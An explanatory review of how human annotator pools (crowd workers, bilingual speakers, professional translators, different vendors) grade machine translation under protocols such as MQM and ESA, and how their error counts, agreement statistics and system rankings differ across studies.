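# Annotator pools in AI output evaluation: how expertise, vendor and training change error counts and agreement

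## How people mark errors in AI translations and how their agreement is measured

People have graded machine translations since at least the 1960s, and the task has stayed broadly the same. An annotator reads a source text beside its machine translation, then scores the translation or marks its errors. Researchers average these judgments over many texts to rank systems and to check whether automatic evaluators can replace human annotators.

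Most of the public data come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an evaluation campaign every year. *In the Blind* (2026) re-analyzes the 2026 release and reports that 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems.

Some annotators translate for a living, some simply speak both languages, and some have spent years marking errors by one particular set of rules. The people who judge the outputs in one evaluation are its annotator pool. A pool's character depends on how its members were recruited, screened, trained and paid, often by a vendor, a company that finds and manages annotators for whoever commissions the evaluation. Changing the pool changes both the number of reported errors and how much the annotators agree, so it matters which conclusions about the systems hold across different pools.

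### Four protocols

What an annotator does depends on the protocol: the written rules for what to mark, how to grade it and how a score results.

DA+SQM (direct assessment with "scalar quality metric" guidelines) is the simplest protocol. The annotator reads a segment, which may be a sentence or a paragraph, and rates it with a slider from 0 to 100 that has descriptions at points along the scale, without marking errors. WMT adopted it in 2022, largely because it is cheap. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that a segment can cost up to ten times as much under an error-marking protocol that needs trained experts. However, DA+SQM scores vary widely, so organisers need more of them per system, and they don't show developers where a translation went wrong.

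In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator highlights every error, assigns it a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style, and grades its severity. A formula turns these marks into a score, so the annotator never gives an overall rating. Each highlighted stretch is an error span, and the average number of spans per segment is the error density. MQM began in European research projects as a general framework that users could adapt to their needs. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the WMT version. It defines a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a visible or important place. A minor error is one a reader would notice but not be misled by. A third grade, "neutral", marks personal preferences and does not affect the score.

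The weights are as follows:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (segment too garbled to pick out single errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

A perfect score is zero. Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10 and resampling their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between stability and the ability to tell systems apart. Minor punctuation errors get a very small weight because they rarely affect meaning and software can easily fix them. Annotators mark no more than the five worst errors in a segment, so a segment with nine major errors gets the same 25 points as one with five.

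Kocmi and colleagues give an example from their data in which a machine translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben." The verb *eingegeben* means entering something such as a password; entering a place would be *bin eingetreten*. An MQM annotator might mark the verb as a major mistranslation and the lower-case *ich* at the start as a minor spelling error, a category that covers capitalisation, for a score of 5 + 1 = 6. Other competent annotators might score it differently. One might mark only the verb (5), while another might think any reader would guess the meaning, mark the verb as minor and ignore the lower-case *ich* (1). WMT averages the annotators' scores, so the segment would score (6 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 4.

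Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues designed as a compromise, keeps the highlighting but drops the categories. The annotator marks each problem as minor or major, uses a special tag for missing content, and then, with all the marks still in view, gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. This score determines how the systems rank. In the burrata sentence, the ESA annotator marked both *eingegeben* and the auxiliary *habe*, because the wrong verb led to the wrong auxiliary, and gave the translation 70. Converting those marks into points with the MQM weights would count a single mistake twice, which is one reason Kocmi and colleagues prefer the direct score. Another is that a paragraph twice as long, with errors at the same rate, would receive twice the penalty.

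*Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls MQM and ESA the de facto gold standards at WMT, but ESA is still changing. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive form, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same source side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) developed this form in *Contrastive ESA*. They also replaced the free slider with steps of 5 points and wrote fuller descriptions of each score range. For example, a score between 65 and 80 now stands for a good translation that needs light proofreading.

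In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) instead restore detail. Their protocol, RATE, is for systems close to human quality. For these systems, they consider two grades of severity too coarse and MQM's full list of some 200 subcategories unmanageable. A RATE annotator picks from about ten categories, grades each error from 1 (arguable) to 5 (critical), explains it in a comment, and then gives separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The RATE score is the sum of the severities. For comparison with MQM, Popov and colleagues count severities 4 and 5 as major, 2 and 3 as minor, and ignore 1.

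### What "annotator background" runs together

Research papers tend to describe their annotators only as "experts" or "professionals", a habit Popov and colleagues criticize. These terms conflate four things that can vary separately.

Annotators differ in their fluency in both languages, their translation experience and their training in the annotation protocol. A bilingual speaker with no translation experience will probably catch an error like *eingegeben*. Translation experience helps an annotator judge whether a free rendering is legitimate or has lost something, but a good translator may have no training in the protocol. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt (2014), in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, found that professional translators knew intuitively how to repair a sentence but were not used to classifying its errors, and that the training materials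 assumed more linguistics than the translators had. Some studies avoid this problem by hiring translators who already know the protocol, such as the professional translators in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), who regularly do MQM work.

Readers most easily forget working conditions, which include pay, time, software and quality control. Kocmi and colleagues paid their MQM-trained annotators double the hourly wage of their other annotators. They also replaced part of the translation with random words in some segments to check whether annotators were paying attention. Marking is tedious, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some of their MQM annotators skipped minor errors to finish faster. Older annotation tools did not let people revise earlier judgments after noticing a new kind of mistake.

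A change of vendor usually changes several of these at once, because the new company recruits different people, trains them in its own way, pays its own rates and may use its own tool. When Kocmi and colleagues ran ESA twice on the same translations, eight bilingual annotators did the first run and ten translators from a different vendor did the second, so any gap between the runs could come from experience, management or both. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise uses data from two settings that differ in annotator pool and platform. Using two such settings is a good way to check whether a finding holds more widely, but it can't show which component caused a difference between them.

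Error counts can differ between annotation campaigns even when all the annotators are professional translators. Zouhar and colleagues ran two English–Japanese campaigns with professional translators, and both included a condition with the same instructions and one translation on the screen. In that condition, annotators spent 167 seconds and marked 3.5 errors per segment in the small campaign, compared with 78 seconds and 1.9 errors in the large one. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to the different annotators and the different selection of systems, but their design cannot separate the two.

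### Where an error begins and ends

Even if a study held all four components constant, its annotators would still disagree, and Lommel and colleagues give the clearest account of why. They asked professional translators from commercial translation companies to mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language directions, using an early version of MQM. Three to five people worked on each direction, with written guidelines and an introductory webinar. On the same 150 Spanish–English sentences, one annotator found 98 issues and another found 255.

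Annotators who notice the same mistake sometimes disagree about where it starts and ends. One Spanish translation had *había sido* ("had been") where it needed *había ido* ("had gone"). One annotator marked only the wrong word, *sido*, and another marked the whole verb, *había sido*. The sentence also translated "first-year student of PPE" as *primer año estudiante de PPE*. One annotator marked the first three words as a word-order error and the other marked all five. Spanish allows two equally good corrections, and whether *de PPE* belongs in the span depends on which one the annotator has in mind. The guidelines asked for the shortest span that contains the problem, but annotators who would correct the phrase differently can still mark different spans.

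It can also be unclear which category an error belongs to. The same sentence translated "You're" as *Es* ("is"). Only one of three annotators noticed and labelled it an agreement error, but it could equally be a mistranslation or an omission, depending on how formal the Spanish should be. Finally, annotators sometimes disagree about whether a sentence contains any errors. In 8% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the language direction, one annotator found none and another found at least one.

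Annotators also disagree when they only score translations and don't mark errors. Knowles and Lo, in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, point out that an ideal translation in one dialect may be an error in another, and that annotators may lack the context to tell whether a translation is correct or only possibly correct. An overly sensitive slider can also move a score by several points. None of these differences comes from carelessness, although haste produces differences too.

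Lommel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. It takes the share of cases on which two annotators agree, $P_a$, and corrects for the share on which they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Each of the 19 words in the Spanish sentence has either an error label or none. The two annotators agree on 15 words, so $P_a$ = 15/19 = 0.79. Much of this agreement is on words that neither of them marked. The first annotator left 14 words unmarked and the second left 12; both used "word order" (on 3 and 5 words) and "mistranslation" (on 1 and 2). Chance agreement is therefore (14×12 + 3×5 + 1×2) / 19² = 0.51, and kappa is 0.57. Over the whole study, kappa for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, with an average of 0.30. Lommel and colleagues note that most such tasks require at least 0.85.

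That score is very poor, but word-level kappa is a strict measure here. If one annotator marks *sido* and the other marks *había sido*, it counts a partial disagreement even though both caught the error. This pair agrees on two out of three error types if we ignore where in the sentence they marked them. In German–English translations, annotators disagreed on whether a sentence had a word order error in 8.9% of comparisons, and on where the error was in 24.2%. Kappa's correction for chance agreement is also debatable, since translators who are unsure don't pick labels at random.

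### A strict pool and a lenient pool

Averaging partly cancels out differences between individual annotators, but not differences between whole pools. If system A makes 4 real errors per segment on average and system B makes 2, a strict pool that finds 80% of them will count 3.2 for A and 1.6 for B, while a lenient pool that finds 15% will count 0.6 and 0.3.

| Errors per segment | System A | System B |
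|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 4 | 2 |
| Strict pool finds | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Lenient pool finds | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each pool correctly ranks B first. But anyone comparing A's figure from the lenient pool (0.6) with B's from the strict pool (1.6) will wrongly conclude that A is much better. This mistake is easy to make when the figures come from two different publications.

The ranking stays the same across pools because each pool misses the same share of both systems' errors, but nothing guarantees this. If B's few errors were blatant and A's were subtle, the lenient pool might find 40% of B's and still only 15% of A's. It would then report 0.8 for B and 0.6 for A, and rank them in the wrong order. In practice, nobody has a list of the real errors to check against. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that annotation quality can't be measured objectively, only judged by indirect signs such as how long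 annotators spend and how much their marks overlap with other people's.

Strictness varies even among trained professionals. Freitag and colleagues gave six MQM-trained professionals roughly equal amounts of output from every system, but their average penalties on Chinese–English still ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 points per segment. Rescaling each annotator's scores to a common mean and spread removes some of this variation.

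### What the other measures catch and miss

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two annotators and with missing judgments. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a "unitized" version, which is made for tasks in which annotators decide where each unit starts and stops, so it suits error spans better than kappa does. Because alpha is a single number, a low value does not show whether the annotators in a pool overlook errors or see different ones.

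Precision and recall compare two sets of marks by treating one as the answer key. Precision is the share of the other set that matches the key, recall is the share of the key that the other set found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the strict pool's marks on system A are the key and include everything the lenient pool marked, the lenient pool's precision is 100%, its recall is 0.6/3.2 = 19%, and its F1 is 0.32. Someone who saw only the F1 would think the pools disagreed about most errors, but the precision shows that the strict pool disputes none of the lenient pool's marks.

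Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Kocmi and colleagues accept an overlap of a single character, whereas *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* measures overlap character by character and gives only partial credit when the severities differ. Lenient matching raises the overlap with annotators who mark more spans. When Kocmi and colleagues tested intra-annotator agreement by having MQM annotators repeat their work two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped. The overlap with a different pool was 50%, but this was because that pool had marked about seven times as many spans, so the higher figure is poor evidence that the annotators agreed more with that pool than with themselves.

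Rank correlations, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, compare the order of two sets of scores but not their size. The strict and lenient pools put A and B in the same order, so their correlation across systems is perfect despite a fivefold gap in the counts. Zouhar and colleagues instead use mean absolute error, the average distance in points between two annotators' scores for the same translation. It fell from 15.9 under the older ESA instructions to 13.4 with clearer guidelines, a tutorial and the stepped scale. This measure does reflect differences in strictness, but two annotators who gave every translation 80 would agree perfectly by it, even though their scores wouldn't distinguish better translations from worse ones.

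Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that two evaluations put in the same order. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, 13 sets of translations made 78 pairs, so each swapped pair lowered accuracy by 1.28 percentage points. A swap between two nearly equal systems lowers accuracy as much as a swap between the best and the worst.

Low error counts make all of this harder because they produce ties, which are no evidence for either system. In WMT's own MQM data for 2023, 30.8% of segments had no marked errors, while 5.2% scored 100 under DA+SQM. Kocmi and colleagues therefore chose a variant of Kendall's correlation that tolerates ties. If error counts in the two imaginary pools vary randomly around their averages (a Poisson distribution), the strict pool gives A and B the same count on about 15% of segments, and the lenient pool on about 48%.

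A lenient pool also needs more data to reach statistical significance. Under the same assumption, the strict pool needs roughly 15 segments for an 80% chance of showing that B is better at the usual 5% level, and the lenient pool needs nearly 80. Real campaigns need far more because their systems are closer in quality and errors concentrate in hard sentences. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking requires 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. With a fixed budget, a lenient pool is therefore more likely than a strict one to leave A and B in the same significance cluster, a group of systems that the evaluation cannot tell apart.

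## Experiments comparing crowd workers, bilingual speakers and professional translators

In 2017 Sheila Castilho and colleagues compared how professional translators and crowd workers judged machine translations in 11 language pairs. Crowd workers are people who take small paid tasks online, usually without proof that they can translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) report in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that the crowd workers were more accepting in every language pair. They gave higher scores for fluency (how natural a translation sounds) and adequacy (how much of the source's meaning it keeps), and they changed very little when asked to correct the translations. Castilho and colleagues suggested that people without translation knowledge miss the subtle differences that make one translation better than another, and accept sentences that are hard to repair.

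The study came out of TraMOOC, a European project on translating online courses. The project did screen its crowd workers, using test questions to check their accuracy (Moorkens and Georgakopoulou, 2017). Workers also did the correction task first, with the other questions hidden so that these would not influence their judgment. Such checks can catch people who aren't trying, but they can't give workers knowledge of translation.

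WMT has since switched to professionals for its evaluations, so the comparisons with crowd workers now mostly concern past practice. They still matter because they prompted the change and are the closest the field has to controlled experiments on expertise.

### A claim of human parity, retested

A lenient pool can rank systems correctly if it overlooks the same share of errors in each, but it is worse at judging whether a machine has matched human translators. In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, in random order, from 0 to 100, and the team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Under this definition, lenient annotators favour the machine, because each machine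 error they overlook narrows the gap in scores.

Toral and colleagues had five new annotators evaluate the same translations. Two were professional Chinese–English translators, and three were bilingual language technology researchers with no translation qualifications. The annotators saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences before and after it, along with three English versions: Microsoft's human translation, the Microsoft system's output and Google Translate's output. They ranked the three versions from best to worst, with ties allowed. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that infers each competitor's strength from who beats whom.

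Half of the test set had started out in English. WMT had translated it into Chinese, and Microsoft then translated it back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and therefore easier for a machine, and on these sentences the five annotators had no significant preference between the human translation and Microsoft's system. Toral and colleagues therefore compared the two groups on the 299 sentences that Chinese writers had produced:

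| TrueSkill score | Professional translators | Bilingual researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals and the researchers ranked the translations in the same order. The gap between the human translation and Microsoft's system was 1.05 points for the professionals and 0.38 for the researchers, and only the first was statistically significant. The researchers contributed more comparisons (2,088) than the professionals (1,785), so a shortage of data can't explain why their gap wasn't significant.

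The professionals distinguished human from machine translation at a statistically significant level, but the untrained bilinguals did not. That alone does not establish that the two groups differ, and Toral and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

Each group was so small that one unusual annotator could also shift the result. One of the professionals was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so a better sense of what sounds natural in English may explain part of the gap.

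The professionals also agreed with each other more than the three researchers did, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. Kappa for individual pairs of researchers ranged from 0.057 to 0.195. These figures cover only the first 18 documents, because one researcher stopped there. Over all 49 documents, the professionals reached 0.265 and the two remaining researchers 0.196, a much smaller difference. All of these values are low, and the professionals' values come from a single pair of people.

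Some examples show the difference in strictness more clearly than the averages do. One Chinese sentence had originally been translated from an English one about an industrial loft in downtown Los Angeles (DTLA) getting "a cozy makeover". The human translator rendered it as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which omits the loft. Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover." Both professionals and two of the three researchers ranked the human version lower, while the third researcher considered the two equally good. For another clumsy human translation, about an event at a library, both professionals again preferred Microsoft's version, but two of the three researchers saw no difference. The professionals were evidently harder on bad translations, whether a human or a machine had produced them.

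Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed the crowd workers' original scores, keeping only the sentences first written in Chinese. On these sentences, the crowd workers too had scored the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's. Much of the parity result therefore came from the choice of source texts, and only part from the choice of annotators.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, report the same five-person experiment and add others that used only professionals. In one, translators judged whether the human translation or Microsoft's was more accurate. On isolated sentences they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. On whole news articles they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%, which is significant.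 Native English revisers who judged only fluency preferred the human translation even on isolated sentences.

For example, in an article about a Hong Kong festival, Microsoft's system called the event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Anyone reading both sentences notices the inconsistency, but the second name is hard to fault on its own.

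The result also depends on which human translation the machine translation is compared with. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation from a different vendor, whose editors had revised it heavily for fluency. Professional translators did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine translation. A bilingual co-author checked the same 150 sentences in all three translations and found errors in 81 sentences of Microsoft's human translation, 103 of the second vendor's and 118 of the machine translation.

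For evaluating machine translation, Läubli and colleagues recommended using professional translators, whole documents and source texts that are not themselves translations. WMT had already adopted original source texts and document context in 2019. The evidence for using professionals was more limited, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledge, because it came from a handful of annotators, one language direction and only news texts.

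### Crowd and professional ratings of the same ten systems

Freitag and colleagues supplied a much larger comparison in 2021. They took the English–German and Chinese–English test sets from WMT 2020, with 1,418 and 2,000 segments, and chose ten "systems" for each. Three of the English–German systems and two of the Chinese–English ones were in fact human translations. They then collected three new sets of judgments to compare with WMT's own:

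| Judgments | Annotators for each language pair | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 |
| WMT, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0.86 |
| 7-point scale, crowd | 276 for English–German, 70 for Chinese–English | 1 |
| 7-point scale, professionals | 6 | 3 |
| MQM, professionals | 6 different people | 3 |

The 7-point scale ran from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Annotators could scroll through the whole document in all three new sets. For English–German, the four evaluations ranked the systems as follows:

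| System | WMT | Crowd, 7-point scale | Professionals, 7-point scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

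Human-P's rank varies most between annotator pools. Linguists made this translation by rewording an existing human one as heavily as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures, so it is far from literal. It ranked last in WMT's scores, 5th with the crowd and 3rd with both professional pools, which placed every human translation above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. The last place is weak evidence for that, because WMT's English–German annotators were researchers and translators. The actual crowd workers ranked Human-P closer to where the professionals did than WMT's annotators did.

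WMT did use crowd workers for Chinese–English, and one of the human translations came last of the nine systems with a WMT score. The crowd workers who used the 7-point scale ranked it 7th of ten, and both professional pools ranked it 2nd.

Pairwise accuracy differed between the two language pairs. On the 7-point scale, crowd workers and professionals put 42 of the 45 English–German pairs in the same order. For Chinese–English, they agreed on 27 of 44, excluding one pair that the professionals scored equally, where chance would give 22. One reason is that the Chinese–English machine translation systems were very close in quality, with the professionals' averages for all eight falling between 3.89 and 4.03. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the two professional pools agreed on all 44 of those pairs despite using different protocols, and on 44 of the 45 English–German pairs.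 They agreed much less about single segments, where Kendall's correlation between them was about 0.5.

The crowd was also more lenient toward weaker translations. For English–German, crowd workers gave the best human translation an average of 5.31, and professionals gave it 5.16. The weakest machine system, Online-A, averaged 4.85 from the crowd and 3.32 from the professionals. Crowd averages for all ten systems therefore fell within half a point, compared with a range of 1.84 points for the professionals. This would be expected if crowd workers miss a large share of errors, because a bad translation has more errors to miss.

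Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The WMT and MQM scores came from different people using different protocols. For Chinese–English, the task also differed, because WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference, not the Chinese source. The two professional pools also followed different protocols. Only the crowd workers and professionals using the 7-point scale shared a protocol, but each segment received one crowd rating and three professional ratings.

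Averaging three independent ratings cuts annotators' random error by about 40%, so the professionals' ranking would have been steadier even if each professional had been no better than a crowd worker. But averaging more ratings would not lower the average score, so the professionals really were stricter. They also got more practice, since each English–German professional rated about 7,000 segments, while the 276 crowd workers averaged about 50 each.

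### Differences inside a trained pool

Freitag and colleagues' trained MQM annotators differed in strictness on both language pairs, but less on English–German than on Chinese–English. Their average penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment on English–German and from 3.50 to 6.27 on Chinese–English. They also used the error categories differently. One English–German annotator marked fewer accuracy errors than most but used "awkward style" more, and another hardly used that category.

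The strictest and most lenient annotators were 2.77 points apart, compared with 0.82 points between the best and worst Chinese–English machine systems. If each annotator had marked only some of the systems, the ranking would have depended heavily on which annotators marked which systems. The ranking avoided this problem because every annotator marked all ten systems on the same documents, so a strict annotator penalized all of them.

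Freitag and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same MQM ratings to estimate how many ratings per system were needed for the ranking to reach an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full-data ranking. With ten systems, that correlation allows about two of the 45 pairs to be in the wrong order. They estimated 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. WMT's own campaign had collected fewer, roughly 670 and 1,720 respectively. The estimates assume trained annotators, and a noisier pool would need more ratings.

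### The case for a filtered crowd

Before these results, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) made a good argument for using crowd workers. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, they pointed out that the existing experts were not very reliable either. These experts were mostly machine translation researchers who had entered systems in the WMT competition, and they slightly favoured their own systems. Between 2011 and 2014, kappa between WMT annotators ranged from 0.26 to 0.40. When annotators judged the same translations again, kappa between their first and second judgements was still only 0.41 to 0.58, so it makes little sense to screen crowd workers by their agreement with these experts.

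Graham and colleagues checked each crowd worker's consistency by mixing in deliberately damaged copies of some translations and keeping only workers who reliably scored the damaged copy below the original. Workers needed to know only the target language, and they scored one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. Graham and colleagues used this method to repeat WMT's 2012 evaluation for Spanish–English and English–Spanish. The crowd's rankings were consistent with the original ones, and a comparable number of judgments showed statistically significant differences between more systems. Assessing either adequacy or fluency in one direction cost about $40 per system.

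Läubli and colleagues object that this kind of evidence comes from older, weaker systems, and that the crowd workers matched developers rather than translators. The filter is also limited, because a worker who notices scrambled words will pass it but may still consistently miss fluent mistranslations.

In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) used a crowd filtered by quality checks to evaluate stronger translation systems. They hired native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at the platform's minimum rate, to judge German–English translations from WMT 2022. The workers compared each translation with an English reference, and either read the translation or heard a synthetic voice speak it. Only 42 of 225 workers passed the quality checks in the reading condition, and 48 of 242 in the listening condition.

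Even after this filtering, the workers ranked the human translation last in both conditions, significantly below all nine machine translation systems. Their lack of translation experience may be only part of the reason. They were comparing the human translation with a reference that was also written by a human, and a translation worded differently from the reference will look less accurate to someone who can't read the German.

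The reading and listening conditions produced fairly similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between the published ranks. But the correlation between the reading condition and WMT's official ranking, which also came from a filtered crowd, is −0.16. Haq and colleagues' readers scored Online-W significantly above Lan-Bridge, and WMT's workers found the reverse, also significantly. Haq and colleagues had only 349 to 475 judgments per system in the reading condition, against WMT's 2,100, and warn that their ranking may not reflect the systems' true quality. They mainly wanted to know whether listening helps, and it did separate slightly more systems. The study is discouraging as a test of the filtered crowd, though, because the filter removed four out of five workers and the remaining workers' ranking still disagreed with another filtered crowd's.

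### Literary translation

Expertise made little difference to judgments of literary translation when machine translation was weak, even though a translation can be free of obvious errors and still lose the author's voice. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared published translations with Google Translate's. Professional literary translators strongly preferred the human versions, and so did creative writers and copy editors who read only the English.

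Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared how students and professionals evaluated newer systems. They collected 188 paragraphs in four language pairs involving English, German and Chinese, with published human translations and translations from nine machine translation systems. Four students of linguistics, computational linguistics or translation scored all the translations with MQM and on a scale from 0 to 6. For a sample, the students also picked the best and worst of four or five translations. Four professional translators, two of them with published literary work, rated samples from the leading systems on the same 0-to-6 scale and marked errors freely.

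The students preferred the human translation 42% of the time, whether they used MQM or the scale, while the professionals preferred it 94.4% of the time with the scale. When the same students only had to pick the best and worst translations, they preferred the human one 81.1% of the time, so changing the protocol closed most of the gap. The students could apparently recognise the better translation but did not express this in their scores.

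The usual agreement figures would not have revealed the problem. On the scale, students agreed with professionals about as much as with other students (average Kendall correlations of 0.359 and 0.346). They agreed somewhat less with professionals than with other students about which words were wrong (kappas of 0.289 and 0.366).

The percentages are best treated as rough. The professionals judged fewer translations, and each language pair relied on one main student and at most two professionals (German–Chinese had none), so personal taste is hard to separate from training. Zhang and colleagues also count an evaluation as better when it prefers the human translation. That assumption is reasonable for published literary translations whose origin they had verified, but the loft in Los Angeles shows that it is not always safe.

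Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 ordinary readers who read at least a dozen books a year. They gave each reader excerpts from two novels, translated into English from French, Polish or Japanese. Each reader read a published translation and one by a team of AI agents, about 30 pages each, and later compared them in passages of about 300 words.

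Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%) after reading the full excerpts, which is not statistically significant. When they compared individual passages, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant result. The percentages are close, so the larger number of comparisons probably explains most of the difference in significance. But readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, close to chance, and some relied on false clues, such as em-dashes or the belief that AI doesn't swear. People can therefore prefer human translation without being able to recognise it, so asking them which version is human measures something different from asking which is better.

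These readers had no translation training and did not work from the original, yet they preferred the human version, whereas Haq and colleagues' crowd ranked it last. They also earned $27.50 an hour, had plenty of context and did not have to match a reference. Ferstler and colleagues replaced two readers who read too fast and wrote too little. Nobody has tested ordinary crowd workers under these conditions, so part of the effect that these experiments attribute to expertise may be due to pay, time and task design.

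### Evaluation practice now

2022 was the last year WMT used crowd workers who saw only the target language. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional annotators worked on whole documents, using MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest. Outside WMT, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) used translation vendors to assess more than a million words of literary translation from 16 systems in seven language directions, with both MQM and an overall score from 0 to 100.

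Professional pools tend to be small. *MQM-APE* (2024) lists the annotators behind WMT's 2022 MQM data: seven translators for English–German, four for Chinese–English and four for English–Russian. In a pool of four, the choice of annotators can greatly affect the scores. The average penalty from four of Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese–English annotators could range from 4.43 to 5.46 points depending on which four were chosen, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst machine translation systems they evaluated.

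## The same English–German translations marked by annotators from different vendors

In Freitag and colleagues' trained pool, the strictest annotator gave less than twice the average penalty of the most lenient one. Two trained pools can differ far more. Kocmi and colleagues hired three new pools to judge English–German translations that WMT had already evaluated in 2023. One pool repeated WMT's MQM annotation and marked less than a sixth as many errors as WMT's annotators had. The two pools still ranked the translation systems in nearly the same order.

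### Four sets of annotations

The translations came from 12 machine translation systems and one human translator. Kocmi and colleagues took 207 source segments from 74 whole documents. They compared the pools on the 2,027 translations that every pool had judged, or about 156 per system. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used the same 207 segments in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* and report an average length of 18 words.

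Eight bilingual speakers did the first ESA run, and ten translators from a different vendor did the second. Ten professionals who already knew MQM did the repeat MQM run. All 28 of these annotators were native German speakers. Google used ten professional translators for the original MQM run, according to *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023).

| | First ESA run | Second ESA run | Repeat MQM | Original MQM |
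|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 8 bilingual speakers | 10 translators | 10 MQM professionals | 10 professional translators |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.37 |
| Share of major errors | 37% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Penalty per segment | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Direct score (0–100) | 81.8 | 84.5 | none | none |

The labels don't support reading the first two columns as a comparison of less skilled and more skilled annotators. The second ESA pool, made up of translators, marked more than twice as many errors as the first, which consisted of eight bilingual speakers. In discussing this difference, Kocmi and colleagues call the bilingual speakers "experienced annotators" and contrast them with the translators. The first pool may therefore have had less experience of translating but more of annotating. The pools also came from different vendors, which makes the difference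 even harder to interpret.

### Penalties follow the number of marks

The penalties in the table count 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A third of the errors are major, so an average error adds 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 5 = 2.32 points. Multiplying this by the repeat pool's 0.53 errors per segment gives its penalty of 1.2. The same calculation for the original pool gives 7.8, slightly above the reported 7.1, probably because WMT's formula counts minor punctuation errors as only 0.1. The penalty depends mostly on how many errors a pool marks, because the share of major errors hardly varies.

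At 18 words per segment, the original annotators marked an error about every five words and the repeat annotators about every 34. In the original campaign, the human translation had the lowest penalty, 2.96 points. The repeat pool's average over all 13 sets of translations was 1.2, so a reader who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that typical machine output was much better than a professional's work.

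Major errors make up 33% of the marks from both pools. The repeat pool marked 0.17 major errors per segment and the original pool 1.1, so the gap is proportionally as wide for major errors as for all errors. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the repeat pool's count is low mainly because its members skipped minor errors to save time, but in that case major errors should make up a larger share of the repeat marks than of the original ones.

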